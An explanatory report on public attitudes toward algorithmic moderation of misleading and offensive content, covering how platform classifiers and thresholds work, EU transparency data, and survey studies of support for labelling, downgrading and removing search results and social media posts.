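# Public attitudes toward algorithmic moderation of misleading and offensive content

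## What is algorithmic moderation, and how is support for it measured?

Algorithmic moderation is the use of software to detect content that breaks a platform's rules, or to label, downgrade or remove it, with or without human review. Social media companies such as TikTok, YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, use it on posts, images and videos, mainly because people upload so many of them. TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of uploads, according to IT-Online (2026). Search engines apply similar techniques to the pages they list. Pollsters and academics have studied which of these interventions the public accepts, and why.

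A platform can respond to a doubtful item by labelling, downgrading or removing it. Labelling adds a notice that the item may be misleading or offensive. Downgrading shows it to fewer people or puts it lower in a ranking. Removal takes it off the platform or out of search results. Meta's *Transparency Center* lists the same measures as "inform", "reduce" and "remove", and some surveys use those words. Researchers also distinguish hard moderation, which removes posts or suspends accounts, from soft moderation, which labels or downgrades posts. In a search engine, downgrading is hard to detect because every result has some position, and a user who finds a page far down the list cannot tell whether it was put there deliberately. Removal from search results is also weaker than removal from a platform, since the page stays on the web for anyone who has its address.

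Misleading content is false or likely to leave a false belief, whatever its author intended. It includes honest mistakes and genuine photographs captioned with the wrong date. Offensive content is content that some people find insulting, hateful or disturbing, including hate speech. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022), a review of fourteen platforms' rules and more than two hundred papers, treats both misinformation and hate speech as grey areas with no universally accepted definition. Evidence about the world can help settle whether a post is misleading, but mostly not whether it is offensive. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes hate speech as a contested concept that varies with the community, the speaker and the political setting. The same slur can be an attack when a stranger uses it and a term of solidarity among the people it targets. The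 paper also cites a definition of "toxicity" that depends on the reader's reaction, under which a toxic comment is a rude or unreasonable one "likely to make you leave a discussion".

### From a post to a decision

Software finds doubtful items in two main ways. The first is matching, which compares a new item with items the platform has already ruled on. To do this quickly, the software turns each file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares the strings. *Common Automation Models*, a primer from TSPA, the professional association for people who work in moderation, distinguishes two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it matches only exact copies. Perceptual hashes are similar for similar pictures, which lets the software match cropped or resized copies too, though this causes some false alarms.

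Matching cannot detect new content, so platforms use trained classifiers for it. Reviewers label a large set of past posts as breaking a rule or not, and the software adjusts itself until its output approximates their labels. It then gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the post is to break the rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which one model makes the prediction and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer.

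Suppose Dana posts a screenshot of a false headline, "City confirms tap water unsafe for children". The picture's cryptographic hash has no match because Dana's phone added a battery icon at the top. Its perceptual hash nearly matches that of an image that reviewers judged false last week. The near match isn't enough to show that Dana's headline is false, because a tiny edit can reverse an image's meaning. Meta illustrates this problem with three almost identical images, the last of which has two changed words that make its headline true. So another program extracts the text from Dana's picture, and a classifier gives it a score of 0.84.

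Suppose the platform removes anything that scores 0.95 or more, downgrades anything from 0.80 to 0.95 and queues it for human review, labels anything from 0.60 to 0.80, and leaves the rest alone. The software downgrades Dana's post within seconds, so it appears lower in her friends' feeds. The next day a reviewer confirms that the headline is false but thinks a label is enough, and replaces the downgrade with one. The platform adds the reviewer's verdict to the data for the next round of training. Dana, who never noticed the downgrade, sees the label and appeals. Software found, scored and downgraded the post, but a person chose the label. A survey question about "decisions made by algorithms" could therefore refer to nearly all of this process or to very little of it.

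### The threshold

The cut-off points in Dana's case are choices, and no choice is free of error. Imagine a million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule, and a platform that removes everything above a single threshold. With an invented but plausible classifier, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Rule-breaking posts removed | Rule-breaking posts missed | Innocent posts removed | Share of removals that are correct |
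|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 0.90 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 600 | 91% |
| 0.97 | 3,500 | 6,500 | 70 | 98% |

Engineers call the last column precision. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches (85%, 60% and 35% in the three rows). Raising the threshold increases precision but reduces recall, and lowering it does the reverse; only a better classifier improves both. In the top row, the system removes only about one innocent post in 200, but more than a third of its removals are mistakes because innocent posts outnumber rule-breaking ones 99 to 1.

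The same arithmetic explains why official error figures can differ so much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people produce on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of all content and the second is a share of enforcement actions, though a user whose post was removed will care more about the second.

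Neither figure covers what the systems miss, but the reports that platforms file in the European Union do. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported that its automated systems had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, which means they missed about half of what they should have caught. It also reported an accuracy of 1.00, but a system that misses a great deal can still get nearly every post right, because nearly all posts break no rules (the middle row of the table has an accuracy of 99.5%). Some of the other filings are hard to believe, such as YouTube's, which reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for advertisements.

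"Correct" in these figures means only that Meta followed its own policies, as judged by reviewers who re-examine samples of the content it acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). It does not measure what researchers on public attitudes call outcome alignment, which is agreement between a moderation decision and what the respondent would have decided. Errors are also unevenly distributed. Hartmann and colleagues put five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that all of them let through too much hate speech in coded language and flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies to hate speech, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people. One threshold can therefore be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

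### How much of it is automated?

The best public record of moderation decisions comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires platforms to give users a reason for each restriction and file a copy with the European Commission. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* keeps a running count of decisions over 180 days, which has stood at 3.8 billion from 367 platforms, with 43% of decisions fully automated. That percentage is a poor guide to social media. On a separate site that re-tabulates the filings, also titled *DSA Transparency Database*, Maynard warns that a few marketplaces dominate the totals and that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

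Among social media platforms, TikTok is the clearest case of automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues found that it marked 91% of its EU decisions in late 2025 as fully automated. For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today (2026) reports about 104 million removals in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. It also reports a moderation staff of 3,738, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Worldwide, IT-Online reports that automated systems made about 97% of TikTok's removals in early 2026, and that the company later reinstated 8.8 million videos, close to 5% of the number removed.

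For other companies, the reported extent of automation varies by source. X marked almost all its decisions in the EU database as manual, although many came almost instantly after the post. Facebook and Instagram classified none of theirs there as fully automated, while Meta's summary reports for the same months described extensive automation. This is partly because "automated" can refer to either detection or the decision itself. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, explains that the database records the two in separate fields. Pinterest reported human detection followed by partly automated decisions in 99% of cases, a sequence few survey respondents would guess. It is safe to say that software does most of the moderation on the largest platforms, but there is no precise figure for the industry.

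The filings also hint at which measures platforms use. For synthetic media (artificially generated or altered images, audio and video), *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counts about 130 million removals and 1.4 million labels between September 2023 and April 2026. These counts rely on the platforms' own tags, and a decision tagged as involving synthetic media may have had nothing to do with the content being synthetic. Still, labels are far more prominent in public debate than in these filings.

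The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) states that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. By then, users had appealed at least 165 million decisions since the law took effect and won 30% of those appeals. Platforms therefore restored tens of millions of Europeans' posts and accounts, but the 30% is not an error rate for all decisions, because people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal.

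### Meta's change of course in 2025

Until 2025, Meta paid outside fact-checkers in the United States to rate doubtful posts. It labelled posts that were rated badly and applied penalties such as showing them to fewer people. In January of that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would drop the programme and loosen its filters. The software would still scan for illegal and severe violations, but it would act on milder ones only after a user reported them, and it would require a higher score before removing anything. These changes moved Meta down the table above. Zuckerberg called them a tradeoff and conceded that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

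Meta ended its US fact-checking program on 7 April 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta ends fact checking program in favor of community notes* (2025). Under its replacement, Community Notes, users write the corrections, and a note appears only when contributors who normally disagree both rate it helpful. Posts with notes are labelled but no longer downgraded, as fact-checked posts were. Mündges's *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the US scheme had 1.4 million contributors and a little over 50,000 notes, and Meta had begun tests in sixteen Latin American countries. Meta soon returned to automation, and its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" in which people still write the policies and rule on appeals over disabled accounts. Americans surveyed in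 2021 about Facebook's fact-check labels were judging a system that no longer exists.

### How surveys measure support

The simplest instrument is the agreement scale. Respondents read a statement, such as "Social media companies should remove false information", and pick a point between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Scales are cheap and easy to compare, but they let people endorse a benefit without considering its downsides, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. A forced choice includes the downsides in the question. Pew Research Center's *Mixed views about social media companies using algorithms to find false information* reports a November 2021 survey that put the threshold problem in everyday language. Americans had to choose between quick decisions that take down some accurate information by mistake and accurate decisions that leave some false information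 up for longer. People who would reject both options, or want something in between, cannot express that view in a forced choice.

Vignettes replace the general statement with a short description of a particular post and what the platform did to it. If researchers randomly vary one detail, such as whether a person or a program made the decision, any difference between the groups' answers beyond what chance would produce comes from that detail. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once, such as the post's topic, its author, the harm it did, the measure taken and the decision-maker. Each respondent judges a handful of cases. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of one by averaging over the others. If respondents accept 58% of the decisions that a human reviewed and 52% of those that software made alone, human review raises acceptance by six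 percentage points in that design. The method is good at showing which features affect people's judgments, but less good at measuring overall support, because the result depends on the mix of cases the researchers include. It also records reactions to imaginary posts by other people.

Survey results depend as much on who answers as on what they read. A representative sample resembles the population being studied, ideally because researchers drew names at random from a list that covers nearly everyone in it. A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach, such as students or paid volunteers on a crowdwork site, who are often younger and more comfortable online. With a random sample of 1,000 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. A convenience sample of 10,000 has no such guarantee, because adding more people doesn't correct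 for the kinds of people who are missing. Researchers can still use a convenience sample for an experiment, because they randomly assign participants to see different versions, but the effect may differ among the kinds of people who never signed up.

Many studies use odds ratios to report how strongly a predictor is associated with support. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an answer are multiplied when the predictor rises by one unit. Suppose that 60 of 100 people who trust a platform favour removal, compared with 40 of 100 people who do not trust it. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the first group and 40 to 60, or 0.67, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, although people in the first group are only 1.5 times as likely to favour removal (60% against 40%). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 means that support falls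 as the predictor rises. An odds ratio of 1.5 for each step on a five-point scale compounds to about 5 between the two ends, so a scale can be a stronger predictor overall than a yes-or-no trait with a higher odds ratio.

An odds ratio from a survey describes an association, and the one in the example has several possible explanations. Trust in a platform may make people more willing to let it remove content, people may come to trust a platform because it removes content they dislike, or party loyalty may drive both trust and support for removal. Statisticians can adjust for party if the survey asked about it, but not for anything the survey left out. Vignette and conjoint experiments avoid this problem for features of the case by varying them at random, but they can't randomly assign a respondent's ideology or age.

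Surveys also differ in what they measure. Some measure support for a policy, such as labeling false health claims. Others measure acceptance of a particular decision about one post. A person may want hate speech removed but still object when a friend's joke is removed too. People who dislike a decision may also accept that the platform had the right to make it, which researchers call perceived legitimacy. Support for government regulation is about who writes the rules, and it doesn't show whether people want more or less content removed, because a law could require either. Pew's respondents distinguished between such questions: 38% thought software for finding false information was a good idea for society, 72% had little or no confidence that the companies would use it properly, and 53% worried more that government would regulate it too little than too much.

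## Do people want search engines to label, downgrade or remove results?

Most American adults support labelling misleading and offensive search results, and fewer support downgrading or removing them. The main evidence is a survey by Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh (2024), reported in *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search*. They knew of no earlier study of users' views on moderation in web search. Later studies have addressed narrower questions. Jhaver (2026), in *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, studied the queries that search engines suggest as people type, and Lloyd and Umbach (2025), in *Right to Be Delisted?*, asked about pages that laws force search engines to drop.

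### The survey

On 22 August 2022, Urman and colleagues surveyed 398 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Prolific selected them to match the adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. Half were women, the average age was 46, and about three-quarters were White. A matched sample is better than an ordinary convenience sample, but everyone in it had chosen to join a survey site, and the matching did not cover politics. Conservatives were less supportive of moderation, so if the sample had too few of them, the support levels are too high. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points for results near 50%, and a little under four for results near 85%.

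Respondents read short descriptions of three ways to treat websites with misleading content: labelling them (for example, with a "misleading" icon next to the link), downgrading them (so that people find the link only if they click through to page two or three) and removing them. They rated each measure on a seven-point scale from "definitely oppose" to "fully support", then did the same for "content that some users can find offensive or disturbing".

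Urman and colleagues deliberately left out definitions and examples because they wanted people's general attitudes, so two people who give the same answer may have different sites in mind. One person who opposes removal may be thinking of a page about miracle cures, and another of a newspaper they like but their neighbour calls propaganda. The question also covered only misleading sites, so respondents did not have to consider the accurate sites that a real search engine would downgrade by mistake. It did not mention software either, so the answers show what people think of the three measures, not whether they mind an algorithm applying them.

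### Support for each measure

The table counts everyone who at least "somewhat" supported or opposed a measure. The remainder chose the midpoint.

| Measure | Misleading: support | Misleading: oppose | Offensive: support | Offensive: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 84% | 10% | 85% | 8% |
| Downgrading | 64% | 22% | 54% | 32% |
| Removal | 58% | 30% | 43% | 41% |

Support for labelling was almost the same for misleading and offensive content, but support for downgrading was 10 points lower for offensive content, and support for removal was 15 points lower. This may be because a warning barely affects readers who aren't offended, while removal takes the page away from them too. The wording may also have widened the gap, since "some users can find" prompts respondents to imagine content that upsets other people. The shares of respondents supporting and opposing the removal of offensive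 results are too close for a sample of this size to show which is larger.

Respondents could support as many measures as they liked, so these figures don't show that people want labels instead of removal. If 84% support labelling misleading results and 58% support removing them, at least 42% must support both. Some of those people may want labels for doubtful sites and removal for flagrant ones, while others may think removal is best but would accept a label. Only a question that made respondents choose between the measures could distinguish these groups.

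Urman and colleagues first checked whether the differences could be due to chance with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which is meant for separate groups of people. The same people gave all six ratings, so a test for repeated answers, such as Friedman's, would have been correct. The error does little harm because they then ran Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare answers from the same person, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Of the 15 pairs, 13 differed by more than chance would explain. The exceptions were the two kinds of labelling, and removing misleading results compared with downgrading offensive ones (58% and 54%).

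The paper's most quotable result, support for labelling, differs between sections. The results section reports 84% for misleading content and 85% for offensive content, but the discussion reports 74% and 77%. The lower figures equal support minus opposition (84 − 10 and 85 − 8). They are also close to what the paper's regressions imply for respondents who chose "support" or "fully support", excluding those who only "somewhat" supported labelling. The discussion also describes removal as the only measure that more than 10% of respondents oppose, although 22% and 32% opposed downgrading. Urman and colleagues write in their conclusion that over 10% "strongly oppose" removal, so the discussion may count only the firmer answers throughout. The results section is the safer source because they explain there which answers they counted.

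### Which respondents were more supportive?

Urman and colleagues then ran six ordinal logistic regressions, one for each combination of measure and content, using 389 of the respondents. An ordinal regression uses the order of the seven answers without assuming that the steps between them are equal. It can be written as:

log [ P(answer above *k*) / P(answer at *k* or below) ] = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₃*x*₁₃ − *c*ₖ

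Here *k* is a point on the scale, each *x* is one of thirteen predictors, each *b* is that predictor's coefficient, and *c*ₖ is a cut-point that reflects how common the answers above *k* are. A positive coefficient means support rises with the predictor when the other twelve stay the same. The odds ratio is exp(*b*), which is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient. The model has only one *b* per predictor, so it assumes that a predictor multiplies the odds by the same amount at every point on the scale, whether the step is from "definitely oppose" to "oppose" or from "support" to "fully support". This is the proportional odds assumption.

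The coefficients are below, with those that pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance in bold.

| Predictor | Label misleading | Downgrade misleading | Remove misleading | Label offensive | Downgrade offensive | Remove offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology (liberal to conservative) | **−0.25** | **−0.21** | **−0.21** | **−0.15** | **−0.10** | −0.04 |
| Trust in results | **0.54** | **0.28** | 0.15 | **0.24** | 0.04 | 0.10 |
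| Perceived independence | 0.06 | **0.22** | **0.26** | 0.14 | **0.31** | **0.31** |
| Sex (male) | 0.08 | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.02 | **−0.51** | −0.24 |
| Race (White) | 0.34 | −0.09 | −0.19 | 0.28 | −0.20 | **−0.48** |
| Age (per year) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Education | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Google use | **0.17** | **0.28** | **0.17** | **0.20** | 0.13 | 0.09 |
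| DuckDuckGo use | −0.06 | −0.09 | **−0.14** | −0.08 | **−0.13** | **−0.18** |
| Bing use | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | **0.12** | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Yahoo use | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.12 | **0.13** |
| Yandex use | −0.13 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ecosia use | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |

These coefficients are log-odds, the *b* in the formula. The paper describes them as exponentiated, which would make them odds ratios, but that must be a mistake, because many of them are negative and an odds ratio can't be. The coefficient of 0.54 therefore means that each extra point of trust multiplies the odds of supporting labels on misleading results by exp(0.54), or about 1.7. An odds ratio of 0.54 would mean that each point nearly halves those odds.

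Ideology has the most consistent association with support. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 10 (extremely conservative), and for removing misleading results the coefficient is −0.21 per point. In the model, the odds of greater support for a fairly conservative person at 8 are therefore about 0.28 times those for a fairly liberal person at 2 (exp(6 × −0.21) ≈ 0.28). For illustration, if 75% of people at 2 supported removal, about 46% of people at 8 would. The coefficient's 95% confidence interval gives a range of about 35% to 58% for that second figure.

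The same six-point move matters much less for offensive content. It would lower support for removing offensive results from 50% to about 44%, a drop that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Of all the measures, this one divides the public most evenly and shows the smallest difference between liberals and conservatives. Conservatives are less keen on moderating misleading content in particular, perhaps because they expect search engines to judge it unfairly, though the survey didn't include a question about that.

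The study's six regressions have thirteen predictors each, giving 78 coefficients, of which 23 are significant at the 5% level. About four would be expected by chance if none of the predictors were related to the outcomes. Nine of the 23 also pass a much stricter test (p < 0.001): four for ideology, three for perceived independence, and one each for trust and DuckDuckGo use. Chance is a poor explanation for these nine, but a better one for the results on race, Bing and Yahoo, each of which is significant in only one regression, and only just. Urman and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons when they compared the measures with each other, but not in the regressions.

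The result for sex is a little firmer. Men's odds of greater support for downgrading offensive results were about 0.6 times women's, and the difference remained when Urman and colleagues replaced sex with gender and included non-binary respondents. They suggest that women and non-White people want more done about online abuse because they face more of it, but did not test this.

No coefficient for age or education is statistically significant, but with fewer than 400 people, this is weak evidence that these traits don't matter. The age coefficients are per year and have standard errors of about 0.01, so a 40-year age gap could roughly double or halve the odds of support without the effect reaching significance.

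### Trust in the results and belief in independence

Trust in search engines and their perceived independence were associated with support for different types of moderation. Urman and colleagues measured trust by averaging agreement with three statements: that search results tend to be fair and neutral, accurate, and relevant. They measured perceived independence with two statements: that search engines are free most of the time from undue political or government influence, and from undue business or commercial influence.

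People who trusted search results more were more likely to support labelling both misleading and offensive results. People who believed more strongly in search engines' independence were more likely to support removing both kinds and downgrading offensive results. Only support for downgrading misleading results was associated with both trust and perceived independence. Suppose two otherwise similar people average 3 and 6 on the trust statements. If the first has a 70% chance of supporting labels on misleading results, the model's estimate for the second is about 92%. Similarly, if someone has a 35% chance of supporting the removal of offensive results, an otherwise similar person who scores three points higher on perceived independence would have about a 58% chance.

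Urman and colleagues suggest that even people who trust search engines support drastic measures only if they also think the engines are independent enough to be fair. This makes sense because a label leaves the decision with the reader. Someone who thinks a search engine is unduly influenced by advertisers can ignore its "misleading" icon and click anyway, but they can't click on a removed result and usually won't know it is missing, so they have to rely on the company's motives.

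In this explanation, trust works differently depending on perceived independence, but the regressions had no term for that combination; they estimated the association for each belief with the other held fixed. The bold type in the table also makes the split between the beliefs look sharper than it is, because a significant coefficient next to a non-significant one doesn't mean that the two differ significantly. For misleading content, trust has a coefficient of 0.54 for labelling and 0.15 for removal, and a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that this gap is probably real. The opposite gap for independence (0.06 and 0.26) is borderline. For offensive content, trust's coefficients of 0.24 and 0.10 are too close to tell apart. Trust probably matters more for labelling than for removal when content is misleading, but the rest of the pattern needs testing in a larger sample.

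Trust in search results was a significant predictor for only three of the six combinations, although the paper's abstract describes users with less trust as more likely to oppose moderation in general.

### The search engine people use

Frequent Google users were more supportive of four of the six measures. This is the least reliable part of the analysis, because the proportional odds assumption fails for Google use in all three regressions on misleading content. Urman and colleagues' plots show that heavy Google users were much less likely to oppose moderation, but that Google use made only a slight difference to how strongly supporters favoured it. A single coefficient averages these two patterns and describes neither accurately. Google use also varied little, as more than two-thirds of respondents used Google every day.

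They tried a model that relaxes the assumption, but it fitted the data badly. They then reran the three regressions without Google use. The coefficients for ideology did not change, and those for perceived independence barely changed. Trust became a stronger predictor of support for downgrading misleading results (0.36 instead of 0.28), and DuckDuckGo use became a significant predictor of opposition to downgrading them. The failed assumption therefore casts doubt on the finding about Google users but not on the main findings.

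About 40% of respondents used DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, at least once a year. More frequent users were less supportive of removing misleading or offensive results. Respondents at the top of the seven-point frequency scale had about 0.34 times the odds of supporting removal of offensive results of those at the bottom, equivalent to a drop in support from 50% to 25%. This difference remains after adjusting for ideology, so a preference for DuckDuckGo among conservatives doesn't fully explain it. People who dislike moderation may choose a search engine that they think does less of it.

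DuckDuckGo's users may be getting more moderation than they expect. In March 2022, five months before the survey, its founder announced that it was down-ranking sites associated with Russian disinformation. On a later help page, DuckDuckGo says it doesn't look for anything Russian in particular and attributes the change to a news spam detector that caught a few Russian state sites. It also denies evaluating the "truth" of news stories. But it does lower news sites with a long record of extremely poor journalistic standards. It also takes most of its ordinary links from Bing, which downgrades misleading sites itself, so DuckDuckGo's users presumably get much of Bing's ranking.

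### What search engines do with such results

Search engines rarely remove results just for being misleading or offensive. According to Google's *Maximize access to information*, the company removes ordinary web results only if they contain child sexual abuse, highly personal information or spam, or in response to a request from the site's owner or a valid legal request. Google has stricter rules for search features, such as information panels and autocomplete suggestions, which it says users may take more seriously than a link. Those rules ban hateful content and claims that contradict medical consensus. A page claiming that bleach cures measles could therefore appear among the ordinary links but should not supply the boxed answer above them. Google may also demote a whole site that breaks its rules often. It relies on automated systems first and uses human reviewers for a limited set of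 cases.

Bing's approach depends more on what the user is looking for. According to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, Bing tries to keep misleading content away from people who show no clear intention of finding it, but doesn't remove it from its index entirely. A search for "vaccine side effects" should return medical authorities first, while a search for an anti-vaccine site by name should still return that site. Bing does this mainly through a "quality and credibility" score, described in Microsoft's (2025) report under the EU's code on disinformation. Sites lose points for blurring fact and opinion, and for name-calling, bullying or promoting violence.

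This last part of the score means that Bing, at least, now downgrades some offensive content. Urman and colleagues had concluded from company documents of 2022 and 2023 that search engines moderate illegal and misleading content but, unlike social media, not offensive content. The other engines in their study differ widely in how much they disclose. Yandex, a Russian company, publishes which violations lead to a warning, a demotion or a removal, although journalists and researchers have reported that it also alters results to suit the Russian government. Yahoo's documents mention little beyond removing personal information, and Urman and colleagues found nothing for Ecosia.

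Downgrading is the usual treatment for misleading results, and 64% of respondents supported it. A majority (58%) also supported removing them, but neither Google nor Bing does so as a general policy. The gap between public support and practice is widest for labels, which are the most popular measure but among the hardest to find. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The queries came from social media posts that urged people to search for something, which can lead them to conspiracy theories. About 1% of the queries brought up a warning banner of any kind, and nearly all of those banners warned only that Google had found no good match.

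The banner closest to a "misleading" label warned that the results might not be reliable. It appeared for 301 of the 1.4 million queries in the first round and fewer in the second, and was gone by the third. Robertson and colleagues checked whether Google had dropped it because the results had improved, but many of the same queries still led to poor sites. They also trained a model to recognise the kind of results page that had received the banner, and it picked out 29 to 58 times as many pages as Google had. The banner was also erratic while it existed. When they repeated the same searches every few hours in June 2024, about 3% of the queries that had a banner lost it by the next search.

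Google has also stopped highlighting fact-checks. For ten years, fact-checkers could add a piece of code called ClaimReview to their articles, and Google would display their verdict in the search results. Google (2025) announced in June that it was phasing this out along with several other displays, saying that few people used them and they no longer added much value. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, reported for Poynter (2025) that fact-checkers complained their work would now look like any other link, while a Google spokesperson called the change a "minor cleanup" that affected very few results and no rankings. The display marked the fact-check rather than the misleading page, so it was not quite the label that survey respondents had in mind.

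The 84% and 85% support for such labels is mostly support for an idea, because the labels are so rare that few respondents can have had much experience of them. Some might like them less if a search engine put a "misleading" icon on a site they read. The survey also predates the AI-written summaries that now appear above many search results. Microsoft describes moderating these on Bing by withholding the generated answer or by sending the user to ordinary results instead. Urman and colleagues asked only about links in 2022, so their results are at best an indirect guide to what people would think of either method.

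## What do people want done about misleading and offensive posts on social media?

Most people want platforms to act on harmful falsehoods and most threats of violence, but far fewer want action on crude or insulting posts. Removal is popular only in serious cases. Urman and colleagues' survey on search engines asked about misleading and offensive websites in general. Researchers studying social media have more often shown people particular articles or posts and asked what should happen to each, so respondents were judging the same content.

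### Misleading news articles

Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, asked 500 Americans about 368 news articles. Facebook's software had flagged a little over half of these as worth a fact-check. Each of the others had been the day's most popular article from one of five groups of news sites, ranging from mainstream to low-quality. Four journalists scored the articles from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (extremely misleading). The average score was below 3 for 181 articles and above 5 for 92.

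The raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site. Before starting, they had to pass a quiz on what labelling, downgrading and removal mean, and another on basic political knowledge. Of the 2,185 people who signed up, only 622 qualified. For each article, a rater then went through three steps:

1. Read the article, search the web for evidence about it, and paste in a link to a page on a different site.
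2. Score how misleading the article was, and how much harm it would do if people had false beliefs about its topic, both from 1 to 7.
3. Say whether platforms should act at all and, if so, answer yes or no to labelling, downgrading and removal separately.

This took a median of just under four minutes. Atreja and colleagues planned 54 ratings per article, 18 each from liberals, conservatives and everyone else, so that neither side could outvote the other. The results reflect the opinions of people who had done a little research, which most users don't do before reacting to a post.

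Raters wanted a label in 34% of ratings, downgrading in 27% and removal in 12%. These figures are low partly because about half of the articles were sound. A majority wanted labels on 104 articles and downgrading for 70. Whenever a majority wanted to downgrade an article, a majority also wanted to label it, so raters treated downgrading as an addition to a label rather than an alternative. This was true whichever of the two options the form listed first. Removal was a last resort, since a majority wanted to remove only 12 articles, although the journalists had found 92 seriously misleading.

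The raters did not reach a consensus even after looking for evidence. On 146 of the 368 articles, between 30% and 70% of them wanted a label, and only one article drew more than 70% support for removal. On average, 24% of raters disagreed with the majority about labelling an article, 21% about downgrading it and 11% about removing it. The removal figure is low mostly because there were many articles that almost nobody wanted removed. A platform that never removed anything would have gone against 11.9% of raters on average, compared with 11.1% for one that always followed the majority. Politics accounts for only part of the disagreement. About one in five liberals disagreed with the liberal majority on labelling and downgrading, and a slightly higher share of conservatives disagreed with the conservative majority.

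A platform that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore need a rule for posts that divide people. Acting whenever more than half of raters agree produces the fewest total disagreements between raters and the platform's decisions. Requiring two-thirds would lead to fewer interventions and would protect people whose posts a narrow majority dislikes. But Atreja and colleagues point out that a higher threshold would be worse for a minority targeted by dangerous rumours, because the platform would act on fewer of them.

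They also tested whether platforms need to ask people about the measures at all, or could work out the answer from the scores for misleadingness and harm. For each article they took the average misleadingness score, *M*, and the average harm score, *H*, and fitted an equation to *p*, the share of raters who wanted a given measure. For removal, the equation is:

log [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = −5.259 + 0.728*M* + 0.236*H*

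Each extra point of misleadingness roughly doubles the odds that a rater wants removal, while each extra point of harm raises them by about a quarter. If an article scores 4 for misleadingness and 5 for harm, the equation gives 24% support for removal. Raising misleadingness to 6 increases support to 57%, and then lowering harm to 3 reduces it to 45%.

The equations for labelling and downgrading include an extra term combining the misleadingness and harm scores. The results imply that most raters want a label on any article that scores above 3.95 for misleadingness, and downgrading as well above 4.85, while removal never gets majority support below about 5. Higher harm scores lower all three thresholds. The labelling equation gives an implausible result when a topic has the maximum harm score, predicting that most raters would want a label even on an accurate article.

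The equations agreed with the majority on all but 9 articles for labelling, 18 for downgrading and 5 for removal, and raters were almost evenly split on most of those. The equations can still leave out things that people care about. The satirical site The Babylon Bee had published a story with an invented quotation from Bill Clinton, which scored 6.0 for misleadingness and 4.0 for harm. From those scores, the equations predict about 51% support for removal, but only 38% of raters wanted it, while 78% wanted a label. Perhaps they wanted readers to know the story was a joke but did not want it banned. The equations may also fit well partly because raters scored each article just before choosing measures and tried to be consistent. Atreja and colleagues suggest checking this by having one group give the scores and another choose the measures.

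### Falsehoods with serious consequences

Support for removal is much higher when researchers tell respondents that a post is false and what happened afterward. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment from late 2021 with 2,564 US respondents, matched to the population on age, gender, education, ethnicity and region. Each respondent judged 16 cases, four each on denial of the 2020 election result, claims against vaccination, Holocaust denial and climate change denial.

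Each case described an account, its posts and their consequences. One case might describe an account with more than a million followers that had repeatedly posted completely false claims about vaccines. Kozyreva and colleagues randomly varied who owned the account, the owner's party, the number of followers, whether the posts were completely false or only misleading, whether this was a first or repeated offence, and how serious the consequences were. Respondents first decided whether to remove the posts, then whether to leave the account alone, warn its owner, or suspend it temporarily or indefinitely. The table combines the two kinds of suspension.

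| Topic | Remove the posts | Suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |
| Anti-vaccination claims | 66% | 44% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |
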